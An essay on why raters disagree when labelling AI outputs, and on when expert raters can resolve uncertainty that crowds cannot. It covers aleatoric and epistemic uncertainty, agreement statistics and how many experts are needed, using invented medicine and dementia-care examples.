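# When Experts Can Settle What Crowds Dispute: How Uncertainty Depends on the Observer

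## Why people label the same item differently

Data labelling, or annotation, means attaching judgements to data so that developers can use the judgements to train or test an AI system. The data may be photographs, sentences or text that an AI model wrote. The person who labels the data is called a rater, and each thing they judge is called an item. When the item is an AI answer, the rater typically marks it acceptable or unacceptable, scores it against a written rubric, or picks the better of two answers to the same question.

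Developers often collect several labels for each item, and on some items the votes split evenly. The raters may not have known enough, in which case a specialist might find the item easy. Many researchers instead treat such a split as aleatoric uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that no further information would remove. Specialists are expensive, and whether one is worth paying for depends on which explanation is correct.

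### Crowds, experts and automatic judges

The cheapest human labels come from crowds, which are paid or volunteer raters without specialist training in the item's subject. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, a requester posts a task, several workers complete it, and the requester combines their answers into one label, often by majority vote. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) points out that the requester sees only the submitted labels, and so learns little about what confused the workers.

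An expert is a rater with recognised training or practice in the subject, though each study sets its own threshold. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations, required experts to have at least four years in the occupation and a strong record. On average, they had fourteen years. The experts ranked pieces of work without being told which came from a person and which from a model. One comparison took over an hour on average.

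Experts' time is expensive. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. The rate for oncologists can reach $500, according to *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026). The trade has still grown large. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Smaller teams often do without experts. Of ten researchers interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026), all of whom had worked on labelling projects, seven described limits such as cost and time that kept them from using experts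 regularly.

One response to the shortage is the automatic judge, a language model that a developer prompts to score another model's output. Automatic judges are fast and cheap, but they have known biases. Unell and colleagues note that a judge may favour an answer because of its position in the list, because of its length, or because the same model produced it. The developer therefore still needs human labels to check the judge, and these are expensive enough that Unell and colleagues designed a method to cut the number needed by about a third. In GDPval, the automatic grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The two figures are close partly because the experts' own agreement is modest.

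*EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed protocol for testing AI in companies, uses the usual compromise, in which the judge scores every output and experts grade a small random subset. The analyst then adjusts the judge's overall average by the average gap between the experts' and the judge's scores on the subset. If the judge's average is 80 over a thousand outputs, and the experts scored 7 points lower on average than the judge on the fifty they graded, the estimate is 73. This corrects the average but does not identify the particular answers that experts would have settled, because the experts never saw most of them.

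### Two invented items

Two invented examples make the problem concrete.

**Item A (invented)** is an AI answer that says two medicines are safe to take together. Ten lay raters split 5 to 5 on whether the answer is safe, while 95% of pharmacists call it unsafe.

**Item B (invented)** is an AI answer to someone whose parent has dementia and keeps asking for a spouse who has died. The son or daughter wants to know whether to keep telling the parent about the death. Ten lay raters split 5 to 5 over the advice, and clinicians also split evenly.

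Items A and B are both contested, which means that raters in a given pool label them substantially differently. Item A is also expert-resolvable, because independent experts would largely agree on its label. Item B is expert-divided, because competent experts label it differently even under the same instructions. The ten lay votes are identical for the two items, so a developer who has only those votes cannot tell which item experts would agree on.

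### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the textbook definitions with two examples. The first, for aleatoric uncertainty, is a coin flip. The process has a random component, so even the best model of it can give only probabilities for heads and tails. The second is for epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Someone who knows no Swahili may be exactly as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as they are about the coin, but a dictionary would settle it (it means head). Epistemic uncertainty is therefore the part that further information would remove, and aleatoric uncertainty is the part that would remain. This division depends on what information is given and what ways there are of getting more, so the same uncertainty can change category when the setting changes.

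Suppose that a rater from some pool calls a given item safe with probability *p*. The share of "safe" votes estimates *p*, and the variance of a single vote is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. More votes from the same pool make the estimate more precise, but they do not move *p* itself towards 0 or 1. A thousand lay raters might still split 500 to 500 over Item A. Because this spread would remain even with unlimited votes, it looks like noise that belongs to the item, and the modeller classifies it as aleatoric.

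In *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling*, Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues (2026) say that inconsistency among annotators reflects irreducible ambiguity, "precisely what aleatoric uncertainty captures". They train one set of models on ordinary labels to estimate epistemic uncertainty, then fine-tune a second set on the averaged votes of medical experts to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. Their interpretation is more plausible for experts than for a crowd, and the method improved uncertainty estimates by 9% to 50%, depending on the task. But they score the estimates by how well these flag the cases a model gets wrong. That doesn't show the disagreement is irreducible, because split votes could flag such cases just as well if the raters had merely lacked a test result.

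Other researchers check a score they have already computed against human disagreement. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that a model's aleatoric score for photographs of faces correlated with annotator disagreement at 0.657, where 1 would mean the same ranking. The epistemic score reached 0.586, so the aleatoric score's advantage is real but modest. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), the correlation across 23 emotion categories was 0.489 or 0.556, depending on the type of label, and fell to 0.336 and 0.417 on test data. This is evidence that the score picks out categories over which these raters split, but it doesn't show whether better-informed raters would split too. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding that the score captures ambiguity intrinsic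 to the task. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) is more careful and does not classify label variation as signal or noise at the outset.

### Measuring a split

For a single item the common measure is Shannon entropy, which is higher the more evenly the votes spread over the labels:

H = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the share of votes for label *k*. A 10–0 vote has an entropy of 0 bits, a 9–1 vote about 0.47, and a 5–5 vote 1 bit, the maximum for two labels. Items A and B both have an entropy of 1 bit in the crowd's votes. In the specialists' votes, Item A's entropy drops to about 0.29 bits, while Item B's stays at 1. The crowd's entropy can't predict this difference, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain why with their coin example. A fifty-fifty distribution can represent either a coin known to be fair or complete ignorance about the coin, and its entropy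 is the same in both cases.

The other statistics describe a whole set of items. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the standard formulas. Cohen's kappa compares how often two raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Suppose two raters each judge 100 AI answers. Both call 45 of them safe and both call 35 unsafe, so they agree on 80 and *P*ₒ is 0.80. One rater labelled 60 answers safe and the other labelled 50. If they labelled at random in those proportions, they would agree on "safe" with probability 0.6 × 0.5 and on "unsafe" with probability 0.4 × 0.5, so *P*ₑ is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

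Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups by measuring the share of rater pairs who agree on each item. In a 5–5 split among ten raters, that share is 44%. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be calculated when some labels are missing, and on a rating scale it can give small disagreements less weight than large ones. For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation (ICC) measures the proportion of total variation that comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between raters or random error.

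Kappa can be very low even when raters nearly always agree, if almost every item has the same label. Two raters who each call 95 of 100 answers safe, and who agree on 92 of them, get a kappa of about 0.16. James notes that there is no accepted threshold for good agreement. *EnterpriseVal* uses a threshold of 0.6 and requires the team to revise the rubric whenever a metric falls below it. This rule treats low agreement as a fault in the rubric. If the set is full of items like Item B, a team might be able to reach the threshold only by writing one side's view into the instructions.

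High agreement can mislead too. Harvey and colleagues stress that raters may all misread the concept in the same way.

### Where disagreement comes from

None of these statistics shows why labellers disagree, and the remedy depends on the cause. Harvey and colleagues conducted interviews and reviewed 132 publications, and identified five sources of labelling problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and identity. Four of these closely match familiar reasons for disagreement, but none of the five closely matches missing knowledge.

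| Why raters differ | Example | Category in Harvey and colleagues | Their remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A tired rater marks a rude answer polite because it contains "please" | Error | Retrain raters, give feedback, or drop some raters |
| Ambiguous instructions | The task asks whether there is a dog in the picture, and the picture shows a wolf | Ambiguity | Improve the instructions or the set of labels |
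| An item that lacks the needed information | The task asks whether a child's dose is right, and the text omits the child's weight | Impossibility | Reprocess or filter the data |
| Differing values | The task asks whether a joke about a funeral is in bad taste | Subjectivity | Improve the instructions or the set of labels |
| Missing knowledge | Item A | None; identity comes nearest | For identity: filter raters |

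Extra votes from the same crowd correct carelessness better than any other cause of disagreement. Pradhan and colleagues explain that a majority vote removes random mistakes as long as they are infrequent and independent. If the raters share a bias, the vote can amplify it. But managers blame carelessness too readily. Harvey and colleagues cite an earlier study in which managers treated all low-agreement labels as errors and refused to pay large numbers of workers, although widespread disagreement is more likely a sign of unclear instructions or inadequate data.

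To separate the causes, Harvey and her co-authors suggest letting raters mark an item as impossible to judge, which helps show whether the data or the instructions are incomplete. They also suggest asking the same rater again later. A rater who repeats their answer probably holds a view, while one who changes it may be unsure what the task means. Only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in an archive of language research reported such a check.

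A lay rater who follows the instructions but wrongly accepts Item A has not made an error in the taxonomy's sense. The instructions are clear enough for a pharmacist to apply, and the answer names both medicines, so neither the instructions nor the data are the problem. Values hardly matter here. The remaining category is identity, which covers cases where the rater does not belong to the intended population. Its remedy, choosing different raters, is right for Item A, but its definition fits badly. Under identity, a label's quality depends on who gave it and not on its content, as when an AI system fills in a survey of human preferences. The label on Item A is wrong because of its content, and a lay rater who looked the interaction up in a reliable reference would produce a label as good as the pharmacist's.

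The statistical model in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) has a similar gap. It separates differences of interpretation from measurement error, and allows for items that are hard for any rater, raters' stable habits and passing lapses. But it would apparently count a sincere false belief about two medicines as a difference of interpretation, the same category as a disagreement between equally defensible views.

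Pradhan and colleagues distinguish difficult items from ambiguous ones. Raters need enough expertise to label a difficult item, whereas an ambiguous item is a corner case of the guidelines that even an expert would not know how to label. The wolf picture involves both problems. A zoologist can explain how wolves are related to dogs, but only the requester knows whether the label was meant to include them.

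## Why the same uncertainty is reducible for one observer and not for another

A pharmacist and a lay rater judge Item A from the same text and instructions, but only the pharmacist is nearly sure of the label. The difference must come from what the pharmacist already knows, and information theory gives an exact expression for it.

### What expert knowledge removes

Let *Y* be the label, safe or unsafe, that a randomly chosen pharmacist would give. Let *X* be everything a lay rater can use, namely the text of the answer, the instructions and general knowledge. Let *K* be the further knowledge that pharmacists share. The conditional entropy H(*Y*|*X*) is the average uncertainty about *Y* for someone who has only *X*, and H(*Y*|*X*,*K*) is the average uncertainty for someone who also has *K*.

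By the chain rule of entropy, the uncertainty about two things together is the uncertainty about one of them plus whatever uncertainty about the other remains after learning the first:

H(*Y*,*K*|*X*) = H(*K*|*X*) + H(*Y*|*X*,*K*)

The mutual information I(*Y*;*K*|*X*) measures how much *Y* and *K* reveal about each other. By definition it equals H(*Y*|*X*) + H(*K*|*X*) − H(*Y*,*K*|*X*). Putting the chain rule into this definition cancels H(*K*|*X*) and leaves

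H(*Y*|*X*) − H(*Y*|*X*,*K*) = I(*Y*;*K*|*X*) ≥ 0

The difference is never negative because a person without *K* has to average over the possible values of *K*. Averaging several probabilities pulls them towards the middle, where entropy is highest, so the entropy of the average is at least as large as the average of the entropies.

Suppose a lay rater cannot tell whether the medicines in Item A interact and thinks both cases equally likely. Pharmacists call the answer unsafe with probability 0.95 if the medicines interact and, we assume, 0.05 if they don't. The lay rater's probability of "unsafe" is then 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Someone who knows whether the medicines interact has about 0.29 bits of uncertainty in either case, so this knowledge removes about 0.71 bits.

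For Item B, let *Y* be the label of a clinician picked at random. Clinicians split evenly, so a person with all the clinicians' shared knowledge still gives each label a probability of one half. The uncertainty is 1 bit with or without *K*, so the mutual information is zero.

A developer who can only buy more lay votes should treat the full 1 bit of uncertainty about Item A as aleatoric, but one who can also hire a pharmacist should treat 0.71 bits of it as epistemic.

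### Knowledge can also open a disagreement

The inequality holds on average over the values that *K* might take, but it can fail for a particular item. In an invented example, a batch of AI answers recommends a common painkiller. Lay raters see no relevant difference among the answers and expect a pharmacist to call one in ten unsafe, so their uncertainty is 0.47 bits per answer. Pharmacists notice that in a fifth of the cases the user has mentioned a mild kidney complaint. They split evenly over those answers and unanimously accept the rest. Their uncertainty averages only 0.2 bits, but it is 1 bit for each answer in the kidney cases, about twice the lay figure. A developer who sent pharmacists only the items that lay raters contested would miss this split, because the lay raters found these answers easy.

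New information can also change whether an uncertainty is reducible without changing its size. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example with two independent fair bits, *J* and *Y*, and a sensor that reports only whether they differ. Before anyone reads the sensor, learning *J* would not reduce the uncertainty about *Y*. Afterwards *Y* is just as uncertain, but learning *J* would settle it. Similarly, a lay rater who hears that two medicines are safe together only for people with healthy kidneys is as unsure of the label as before, but now knows to ask about the patient's kidneys.

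A further condition is that the lay rater's probabilities must be the correct averages over what *K* might be, and an overconfident observer's are not. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) trained a neural network on a problem for which they knew the true probabilities. With few examples, the network was overconfident. As they added examples, its uncertainty rose while its predictions moved closer to the truth. If nine in ten lay raters confidently accept a dangerous answer, good information may likewise make them less certain, which would be an improvement.

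### Split votes and individual doubt

The derivation concerns one observer's uncertainty about one label, whereas the entropy of a set of votes measures how evenly the votes are split. If ten raters are all certain of their answers but divide five to five, the entropy of their votes is 1 bit. If ten raters are all as unsure as possible but mark "unsafe" out of caution, the entropy of their votes is zero. The calculation for Item A gave the lay rater a probability of one half, which matches the 5–5 vote, but the vote alone could not have justified that number.

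*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) argues that machine-learning researchers often confuse three quantities. The first is a model's predictive uncertainty, which describes the model's own beliefs. The second is the dispersion of the reference data, perhaps from a human expert, that an evaluator compares the model with. The third is predictive performance, or how well the model's beliefs fit those data. The same distinctions apply to people. A lay rater who is sure that Item A is safe has no predictive uncertainty, while the pharmacists' labels have a dispersion of 0.29 bits. The rater performs very poorly, because 95% of pharmacists would give the opposite label.

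The formula gives the amount by which knowledge reduces uncertainty about an expert's label, and the expert's label may be wrong.

### From earthquake engineering to machine learning

Engineers who assess the reliability of structures already have a definition that depends on the observer. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (the engineers' usual word for aleatoric) if the modeller sees none. Two competent modellers with different budgets can therefore classify the same uncertainty differently without either being mistaken.

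In earthquake hazard analysis, the choice of model can change how much of the uncertainty is epistemic. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* reviews a method from the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee that required analysts to separate epistemic uncertainty from randomness. For a site in the eastern United States, an analyst can treat earthquakes as random events spread evenly over a region, or attribute them to particular faults whose number, position and state of stress nobody knows. Both models give roughly the same average hazard and the same total uncertainty, but the fault model has far more epistemic uncertainty because it replaces randomness with unknown facts. A decision that depends on the epistemic share, such as one based on the median of the possible hazard estimates, therefore depends on which of the two legitimate models the analyst chooses.

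The panel doubted that a decision should depend at all on whether uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic. In its example, the uncertainty about a coin is aleatory before the flip and epistemic afterwards, while the coin is still covered, yet a sensible person would accept the same bets at both moments. The panel thought the decision should depend instead on how far the estimate might move in future. If a later study raises the estimated hazard above the legal limit, the owner of a finished building has to pay for expensive strengthening, whereas a study that lowers it saves the owner little. The builder should therefore allow for a possible increase now. The same reasoning applies to an AI answer about medicines. Before releasing the answer, a developer needs to know whether they could still obtain an opinion that might reverse the decision.

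The panel also recommended showing decision-makers how much the experts' estimates differ, but called that spread only a surrogate for how much the estimate might change. Treating the two as equal assumes that future evidence will prove one of the present experts right. Likewise, the five-to-five split among the clinicians who rated Item B shows how clinicians divide today, but not how much anyone could still learn about the question.

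Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, trace this vocabulary from risk analysis into machine learning papers of the 2010s, and note that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge. Two later works explain this dependence through features, the measurements that a model receives about each case. According to *JUCAL* (2026), a method for calibrating uncertainty estimates, aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a fixed set of features, and a practitioner can reduce it by measuring additional ones. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) adds that doing so lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty. Two classes that overlap on one feature may separate cleanly once the model has a second, but the same examples then have to cover a larger space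 with more gaps. A model that receives the names of both medicines in Item A could in principle predict the pharmacist's label, but it would need evidence about a great many pairs.

### Unlimited data of the wrong kind

Machine learning usually defines epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove. Young proves that this definition can contradict the usual way of measuring epistemic uncertainty. The proof uses an artificial problem with two regions and a hidden fair bit *J*. In region 0, every label is a coin flip, whatever *J* is. In region 1, every label equals *J*. All the training data come from region 0, and the task is to predict a label in region 1.

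Before any data arrive, the observer gives *J* = 0 and *J* = 1 a probability of one half each, so the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. Labels from region 0 are coin flips, and any sequence of them is equally probable whether *J* is 0 or 1. By Bayes' rule, the observer's belief therefore stays at one half, even after a million of these labels. A single label from region 1 reveals *J* and removes the whole bit.

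The standard measure of epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information between the hidden quantity and the label. Here it equals the full bit, and the aleatoric part is zero, because anyone who knew *J* would predict the label perfectly. This contradicts the standard definition, under which none of the bit is epistemic because no amount of training data reduces it.

Young's remedy is to state the acquisition class, meaning the kinds of further data that one may collect. For a class *𝒜*, the irreducible epistemic uncertainty is the lowest level to which any permitted plan can bring the mutual information:

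EU(*𝒜*) = inf I(*J*;*Y* | all data collected), taken over the plans in *𝒜*

EU(*𝒜*) is 1 bit if *𝒜* contains only further labels from region 0, and zero if it also contains one label from region 1. Uncertainty then has three parts instead of two: aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even for someone who knew *J*; sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty, which more data of the same kind removes; and mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty, which only data from a different source removes.

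The result still holds when the labels are somewhat noisy. Suppose labels in region 1 match *J* only 90% of the time. Then 0.47 bits of the uncertainty are aleatoric and 0.53 are epistemic. Labels from region 0 still don't reduce the epistemic part, whereas ten labels from region 1 bring it below 0.01 bits on average.

Applying the construction in Young's paper to crowds and experts goes beyond its theorem, since the paper discusses neither. In this application, the hidden bit is whether the two medicines interact, region 0 is the crowd, and region 1 is the pharmacists. If lay raters split evenly whether or not the medicines interact, their votes provide no information about the interaction, however many are collected. One pharmacist's label reduces the epistemic uncertainty from 0.71 bits to about 0.17. The 0.29 bits of disagreement among pharmacists remain, because they are aleatoric even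 with pharmacists in the acquisition class.

Suppose instead that 52% of lay raters say "unsafe" when the medicines interact and 48% when they don't, and that the developer knows these figures. With about 1,700 independent votes, the developer could then identify the right case 95% of the time, as often as a single pharmacist does. More crowd votes would therefore eventually work, but they would be prohibitively expensive. The developer would also first need expert labels on similar items to learn how the crowd's votes vary with the truth.

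Mixing a few experts into a large pool hardly changes this. Young shows that when a small share of the data comes from the informative source, the amount of data required is inversely proportional to that share. If one rater in 2,000 is a pharmacist and the developer draws raters at random, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 1,000 labels on Item A comes from a pharmacist.

Young argues that researchers' systems follow the textbook definition literally, even if the researchers would say that nobody believes it literally and that "reducible" only meant reducible by some data. For instance, the systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by sampling more from the same source. A labelling team that buys five more crowd votes after every split vote also follows the literal definition.

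Automatic uncertainty scores may not reveal the problem. A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks and measure how much their predictions differ. Young trained sets of eight small networks on the noisy version of the problem. Their disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits by the end, although the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.53 bits throughout. The networks had all converged on a fifty-fifty prediction. A calibration check, which compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, would not have found anything wrong either. Several models trained on crowd labels could likewise all predict an even split for Item A. They would be right about the crowd, but their agreement would not show whether a pharmacist could settle the matter.

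### An observer who knows everything

If uncertainty depends on the observer, we can always imagine a better-informed one. If *K* contains enough information, H(*Y*|*X*,*K*) falls to zero and all uncertainty becomes epistemic. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which becomes predictable, at least to some degree, for someone who knows the coin's full physical state. The seismic committee conceded that leading philosophers of probability recognise only one kind of uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. *It's all in your head* (2026), a paper about fine-tuning arguments, likewise holds that probabilities always express a rational degree of belief, even when the cause of the uncertainty is chance.

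This may well be correct for an unlimited observer, and Young grants that the definition and the measure coincide when the acquisition class is unrestricted. But no developer has access to such an observer. The useful distinction is between beliefs that obtainable evidence would change and beliefs that it would not, and drawing it does not require deciding whether anything is truly random. *It's all in your head* gives the example of someone who knows only that a computer program outputs 1 with a long-run frequency *f*, and has no reason to treat one run differently from another. That person's degree of belief that the next output is 1 has to be *f*, and watching more runs will not change it. The uncertainty is aleatoric relative to watching more runs, even if the program is fully deterministic and reading its code would remove it entirely.

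### Whether to keep the two words

Bickford Smith and colleagues would rather abandon the distinction, arguing that two words cannot cover all the quantities people want to discuss. They propose starting from a decision and measuring uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. The reducible part is then how much that loss is expected to fall with new data, given a learning method and a policy for collecting the data.

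In Item A, suppose that the pharmacists' vote shares are the chances that the answer is unsafe, and that the developer must either release the answer or withhold it. If either mistake carries a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.5 without a pharmacist's knowledge and 0.05 with it. Now suppose that releasing an unsafe answer carries a loss of 100, while withholding a safe one still carries a loss of 1. A developer without a pharmacist withholds the answer, at an expected loss of 0.5. A developer with one withholds it even in the favourable case, because a 5% chance of losing 100 is worse than a 95% chance of losing 1, so the expected loss stays at 0.5. The pharmacist's knowledge removes 0.71 bits of entropy in both settings, but in the second it does not improve the decision. The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" do not capture this difference.

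Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, object that the definitions in use contradict one another. For example, a learner may have concluded that an event is either certain or impossible, without knowing which. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it is defined as the number of hypotheses left. They also cite experiments in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice the estimates measured almost the same thing. In a conversation, uncertainty can also change from one kind to the other between turns. A user's vague question seems irreducibly ambiguous until the chatbot asks what the user meant.

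A 2026 paper by Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier defends the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty. Hüllermeier also co-wrote the survey with the coin and Swahili word examples. As Alamri and colleagues summarise the argument, these terms have meaning relative to a stated setup, which fixes whether the data, the features or the class of models may change. On this view, the critics have found faults in particular formulas but not in the distinction.

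Alamri and colleagues accept that the terms are meaningful once the setup is explicit, but want authors to name the resource that would reduce the uncertainty. In one of their experiments, very small networks remained more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted, no matter how much data they had. The usual test would therefore classify the excess uncertainty as aleatoric, even though larger networks removed it.

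The two camps are closer than their titles suggest, since Bickford Smith and colleagues must specify a data-collection policy before they can say what is reducible, and the defenders must specify a setup. For labelling, the defenders' position seems good enough, provided that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" always appear with the acquisition class. For example, Item A's uncertainty is aleatoric relative to more crowd votes and mostly epistemic relative to pharmacists. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the traditional categories have been useful in structured tasks such as classification, which includes marking an answer safe or unsafe. Their criticism does apply to a pipeline that reports a single "aleatoric" score for each item without stating the acquisition class.

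### When there is no true label to find

The formula seems to assume that there is a fact about *Y* to learn. Whether two medicines interact is such a fact, but there may be no fact about whether a son or daughter should keep telling a parent with dementia about a death, if the clinicians disagree because some put honesty first and others put comfort first. On this objection, there is no uncertainty about Item B, either aleatoric or epistemic, because there is nothing for anyone to be ignorant of.

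The derivation holds even if the question has no correct answer, because it defined *Y* as the label that a randomly chosen expert would give. For Item B, *Y* has an entropy of 1 bit, so one more clinician's answer is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss.

But the objection does expose a way to misuse the formula. Suppose that every clinician who puts honesty first says "tell the parent" and every clinician who puts comfort first says "don't". Adding each clinician's priorities to *K* then reduces the entropy of the label from 1 bit to zero. The votes are now predictable, but the question of which advice is better is as open as before. An all-knowing observer could likewise forecast every vote on Item B without having answered that question.

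For a fall in entropy to show that experts can resolve an item, *K* must therefore consist of knowledge about the subject that any expert in the pool could use. Facts about who is voting do not count, and neither does replacing the pool. A panel of clinicians who all put comfort first would agree on Item B, but only because they were selected for that priority. Uncertainty may also be reducible by asking the family for more facts about the case instead of hiring more experts. If the question had said that the parent forgets the news within minutes and grieves afresh each time, clinicians with different priorities might agree on the advice.

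## How to tell whether experts have settled a disagreement

The calculations for Items A and B started from the share of pharmacists or clinicians who favour each label. A researcher sees only a few labels from each pool, not those shares, and has to infer what kind of item produced them.

Here, a pool agrees on an item if at least nine in ten of its members would give it the same label. With two possible labels, there are five cases: both pools agree on the same label, each agrees on a different label, only the experts agree, only the crowd agrees, or neither pool agrees.

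| Crowd | Experts | Usual explanation | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agree on the same label | The item is easy, or both pools share a mistake | An answer that gives the capital of France |
| Agrees | Agree on the opposite label | The crowd has a common misconception, or the pools understand the question differently | An answer that recommends antibiotics for a cold |
| Splits | Agree | The item is expert-resolvable | Item A |
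| Agrees | Split | Experts see a difficulty that the crowd misses | A painkiller for someone with a mild kidney complaint |
| Splits | Split | The item is expert-divided, or the question is unclear to everyone | Item B |

Experts who agree with each other sometimes contradict crowd workers who also agree with each other. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed 10,461 comparisons of two AI answers, in which two crowd workers and two screened experts each gave a preference. On 2,885 comparisons, the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. On 9.2% of these, the experts preferred one answer and the crowd workers the other. Chance could explain much of this. If experts in general are evenly split on a comparison, and so are crowd workers, then half the time that both sampled pairs happen to agree internally, they will contradict each other. Chance would therefore produce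 the whole 9.2% if about 18% of the 2,885 comparisons were of this kind.

A study that sends experts only contested items will miss these contradictions, just as it would miss the kidney cases, so it should also include some items on which the crowd agreed. But a set of only easy items is no use either. In *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*, three reviewers scored AI answers about a childhood blood disorder, and their medical accuracy scores matched exactly in all 120 cases. The scores were bunched near the top of the scale, so the reviewers had little to disagree about.

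### What a sound comparison needs

Both pools must judge the same items and answer the same question, and each item needs several raters from each pool. Few public datasets meet even these conditions. Jha tried two other collections of human preferences and could use neither, because one had a single rater per conversation and the other's published data contained only combined scores.

The raters also have to work independently, and the researcher has to keep the labels each gave before any discussion. In *Assessing Readability and DISCERN Quality of Osteoporosis Education Materials*, three experts' independent scores differed on 14 of 192 items. They reached 100% agreement only after discussing their differences and letting the majority decide where they still disagreed. The paper reports both figures. If it had reported only the 100% figure, a reader could not have told whether the experts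 agreed from the start or one was outvoted by the other two.

Each label should carry an anonymous identifier for its rater. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) note that most raters judge many items, so one harsh rater affects the labels on all the items they judge. In one simulation, they compared two models using labels on social-media comments. They needed 500 labels to detect that one model was worse if they ignored who had rated what, and 2,500 if they accounted for it.

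Finally, the study has to state who counts as an expert. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) reviewed 112 machine-learning papers and found that 51 gave no explicit criterion. One paper's "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. *ExpertQA* (2023) explicitly required formal education in the field and at least three years of work in it. It recruited these experts through a crowdsourcing platform, so readers cannot tell whether raters are experts from where a study recruited them. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) recommends publishing the selection procedure, the number of items each person labelled and any filtering of raters.

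### Why two or three experts are too few

If a share *p* of experts favours one of two labels, then *k* experts chosen at random all agree with probability

*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The first term is the chance that they all choose the favoured label, and the second is the chance that they all choose the other. For Item A, where *p* is 0.95, two pharmacists agree with probability 0.9025 + 0.0025, or 90.5%. For Item B, where *p* is 0.5, two clinicians agree with probability 0.25 + 0.25, or 50%. Two experts are therefore less than twice as likely to agree on a settled item as on one that divides the profession evenly.

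Suppose half of a developer's contested items are like Item A and half are like Item B. If two experts look at one item and agree, then by Bayes' rule the probability that it is like Item A is 0.905 / (0.905 + 0.5), or 64%. The probability was 50% before the developer asked anyone, so their agreement adds little information.

| Number of experts | All agree on an item like A | All agree on an item like B | Chance that the item is like A if all agree |
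|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.5% | 50% | 64% |
| 3 | 85.8% | 25% | 77% |
| 5 | 77.4% | 6.3% | 93% |
| 10 | 59.9% | 0.2% | 99.7% |

These percentages depend on what share of contested items are like Item A. If only one in five is, an item has a 31% chance of being that kind when two experts agree and a 76% chance when five agree.

Requiring unanimity also discards good items, since five pharmacists will disagree on 23% of items like Item A. With ten experts, the developer can allow one dissenter. That rule accepts 91% of items like Item A and 2% of items like Item B, so if the two kinds are equally common, an accepted item has a 98% chance of being like Item A. But few projects have that many labels per item. Pandita and colleagues give three to five raters per item as the usual number, and cite earlier work that favours more than ten.

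Averaging over many items does not solve the problem. Suppose that pairs of experts agree on 70% of the contested items in a study. About half of the items could be like Item A and the rest like Item B, or all the items could be of a single kind, on which 82% of experts favour the same label. A third expert would not help distinguish these cases, because three experts would be unanimous on 55% of items in either case. With five experts, the rates of unanimity would differ, at 41% for the mixture and 36% for the single kind, but it would take hundreds of items to be confident of the difference.

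An expert may also label the same item differently the second time. In *Can we improve the diagnosis of invasion in encapsulated follicular-patterned thyroid tumors?*, three experts read the same 69 tumours twice. The least consistent expert gave the same answer both times in 64% of cases, and the most consistent did so in 94%. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), the annotator whose labels served as the reference relabelled 232 camera frames three months later and changed 54% of the labels, mostly to a neighbouring category. If two experts with identical views were each this inconsistent, they would disagree fairly often. A study should therefore ask some experts to relabel a few items before it concludes that the profession is divided.

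### Relabelling makes contested items look settled

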